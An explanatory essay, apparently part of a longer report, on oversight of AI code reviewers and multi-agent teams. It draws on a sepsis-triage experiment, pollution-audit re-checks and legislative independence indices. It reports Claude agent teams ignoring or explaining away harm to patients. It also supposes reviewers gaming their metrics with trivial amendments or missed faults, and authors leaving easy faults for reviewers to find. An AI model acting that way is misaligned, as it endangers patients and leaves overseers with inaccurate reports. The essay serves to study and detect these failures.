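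One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Twenty-eight of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 each cost only the $500 for a discharge, the average would be $1,445.

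The teams' programs were less safe. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with two older or smaller models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Good results from a single agent, or from a team on one task, are therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another task.

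Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap with a group chat and with several forms of review. Each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everyone. In another version, reviewers also had instructions to test the safety of the whole system. None of these worked reliably. It worked better when the manager named one coder as safety lead, made it responsible for the safety of the finished program, and let it change any file. In some runs the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone.

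The table shows gains over an ordinary team, averaged across the five models. The last column shows how much of each gain remained after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
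| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |

The group chat's gain was not statistically significant. The safety lead's gain ranged from 79 points with Mythos Preview to none with Opus 4.1.

Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Agents in teams often kept to their assigned parts, and when they saw harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or call it someone else's job. That may be why mutual critique failed, since a reviewer can correctly approve one part of a program even though the assembled program sends sick patients home. The safety-focused reviewers were told to consider the whole system, but they could only ask for changes, whereas the safety lead could make them.

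The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the agents' behaviour. The model that classified the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained little of the gap, and a safety lead without the document gained only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. All five models were from Anthropic.

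An overseer can look for this failure by searching a reviewer's reasoning for cases where the reviewer mentions a fault and then approves the work anyway. The remedy to try is to give one agent responsibility for the whole result, the authority to block or repair it, and a written safety standard.

### When the measures become targets

Rewarding a reviewer for better numbers can make those numbers less informative, because a measure that becomes a target often stops measuring what it used to (Goodhart's law). If M rejected another 140 changes at random, its approval rate would fall from 97% to 90% and it would look much stricter, but it would catch only about 8 more faults. A reviewer rewarded for amendments could request trivial ones, such as new variable names.

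Measures that count both missed faults and false alarms, such as paired discrimination, are harder to exploit. If only changes that remove a confirmed fault count, the reviewer gets no credit for cosmetic requests, though an author that shared the reward could leave easy faults for the reviewer to find. Planted faults are hard to exploit only as long as the reviewer can't tell they were planted.

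Random re-checks help because the reviewer can't tell which verdicts will be checked. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested them as part of a larger reform in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

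Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the limit, often just below it. The reform cut these false reports by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors. The reform made all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much the re-checks alone achieved.

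Re-checking an AI reviewer is less efficient than re-checking a pollution reading, because an unread approval looks correct whenever the work happens to be sound. Suppose a training scheme penalises long reviews, so that reading the evidence costs the reviewer 1 point, and suppose that reading it would reveal any fault. Reading pays only if:

re-check rate × base rate × penalty > cost of reading

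If 20% of reviews are re-checked and 8% of the work is faulty, the penalty has to exceed 62.5 points. If the re-check also covers whether the reviewer opened the evidence, it can catch skipped reading even when the work is sound. The required penalty then no longer depends on how much of the work is faulty, and anything above 5 points is enough. Rewarding agreement with the second judge may teach the reviewer that judge's mistakes, so people should do some of the re-checks.

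### Independence on paper and in conduct

Gujarat's auditors were already subject to formal safeguards. They needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate for inaccurate reports. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. The overseer of an AI reviewer should likewise ask who appoints, funds and instructs the reviewer, and who can replace it.

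*Stronger Legislatures, Stronger Democracies* (Fish, 2006) introduced the Parliamentary Powers Index, which Fish and Matthew Kroenig created to score the formal powers of parliaments. At least five experts per country judge whether each of 32 statements is true, such as that the executive can't dissolve the legislature or that the legislature controls its own funds. The score is the share judged true. Bulgaria scored 0.78 (25 of 32) and Russia 0.44 (14 of 32), although an index of political freedom had rated them equally when they adopted their constitutions. Among the post-communist countries Fish studied, all six that became less free after adopting a constitution scored below 0.60.

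In *Measuring Legislative Power*, Chernykh, Doyle and Power (2017) asked 296 political scientists to weight the index's 32 powers, which had all counted equally. The new scores for 158 legislatures closely matched the old ones, even though the experts strongly disagreed with equal weights. Equal weights do seem crude, since the right to dismiss a government surely matters more than having a secretary. Mullins-Silverstein, in *Comparing Legislative Powers*, argues that a legislature's working rules and conventions are a better guide to its power. Most items in the index record what a legislature is entitled to do, though a few cover conduct, such as whether officials regularly testify at hearings.

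National audit offices, which check how governments spend money, can have much less access and independence in practice than they are entitled to. OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* reports that fewer than half of the offices in a 2023 survey had full access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017. About 74% had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry, which is part of the executive they audit. In a separate survey of 50 offices, unwritten norms and relationships made up 43% of the factors that respondents perceived as weakening their independence and 58% of those they perceived as strengthening it. OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* adds that governments may influence what the offices audit and who leads them.

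An overseer can pair each formal safeguard for an AI reviewer with a check on what happens in practice.

| Question | Independence on paper | Independence in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | A team other than the author's developers chooses the model | The team chooses by catch and false alarm rates, not by approval rate |
| Who funds it? | The reviewer has its own computing budget | It opens all the required evidence, even for long submissions |
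| Who instructs it? | The author's developers can't edit the review rule | The catch rate holds steady before a product launch |
| Who can replace it? | Nobody can switch reviewers after a rejection | Rejected work doesn't pass unchanged with another reviewer |

The power to replace a reviewer matters even when the reviewer is a model with no career to protect. A team that tries five reviewers and keeps the one that rejects least will probably end up with a lenient one, even though no reviewer has changed its behaviour. The same thing happens when plants shop around for an auditor.

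### One supplier or two

When one company supplies both the author and the reviewer, it usually controls the reviewer's model and training, and it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the author. The reviewer may still be good, but the company's assurance is not independent evidence of that.

The technical case for a second supplier is that a model is worse at catching mistakes like its own. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Reviewing helped most when the author and reviewer were models from different families, and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family. An outside reviewer helped less when its solutions more closely resembled the author's. These were open-weight models with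 at most 72 billion parameters, much weaker than today's leading ones.

Some coding products already combine models from different suppliers. GitHub (2026) offers a reviewing agent called Rubber Duck, which uses a GPT model to review a Claude model's work and a Claude model to review a GPT model's. In GitHub's own tests on difficult coding problems, adding a GPT-5.4 reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub reports no comparison with a Claude reviewer, so some of the gain may come from having any second opinion. The model being reviewed also decides when to request many of these reviews, so Rubber Duck is more a source of advice than a check on a model that avoids scrutiny.

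A second supplier also has disadvantages. The customer pays for another service and has to share its code with another company. The author's developer can give its own reviewer access to the author's full reasoning or internal activity, but may refuse to share these with a competitor.

The outside model may also be too weak. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check advanced mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in answers from the stronger models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results do not clearly support using another supplier. Gemini and GPT-5 were both worst at rejecting errors in Gemini's answers, so those errors may just have been hard to find. Leading models from different companies also share many errors.

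The value of adding an outside reviewer depends on its ability and on how much its misses overlap with the existing reviewer's. Suppose the existing reviewer catches 60% of the author's faults. Adding an equally able reviewer from the same company would raise the combined catch rate to 65% if the correlation between their misses were 0.8. Adding a weaker outside reviewer that catches only 50% would raise it to 73% if the correlation were 0.3, but would add almost nothing if it were 0.8. Replacing the existing reviewer with the outside one would lower the catch rate to 50% whatever the correlation. Before paying for a second supplier, the overseer can measure the overlap by testing both reviewers on faults the author has actually produced.
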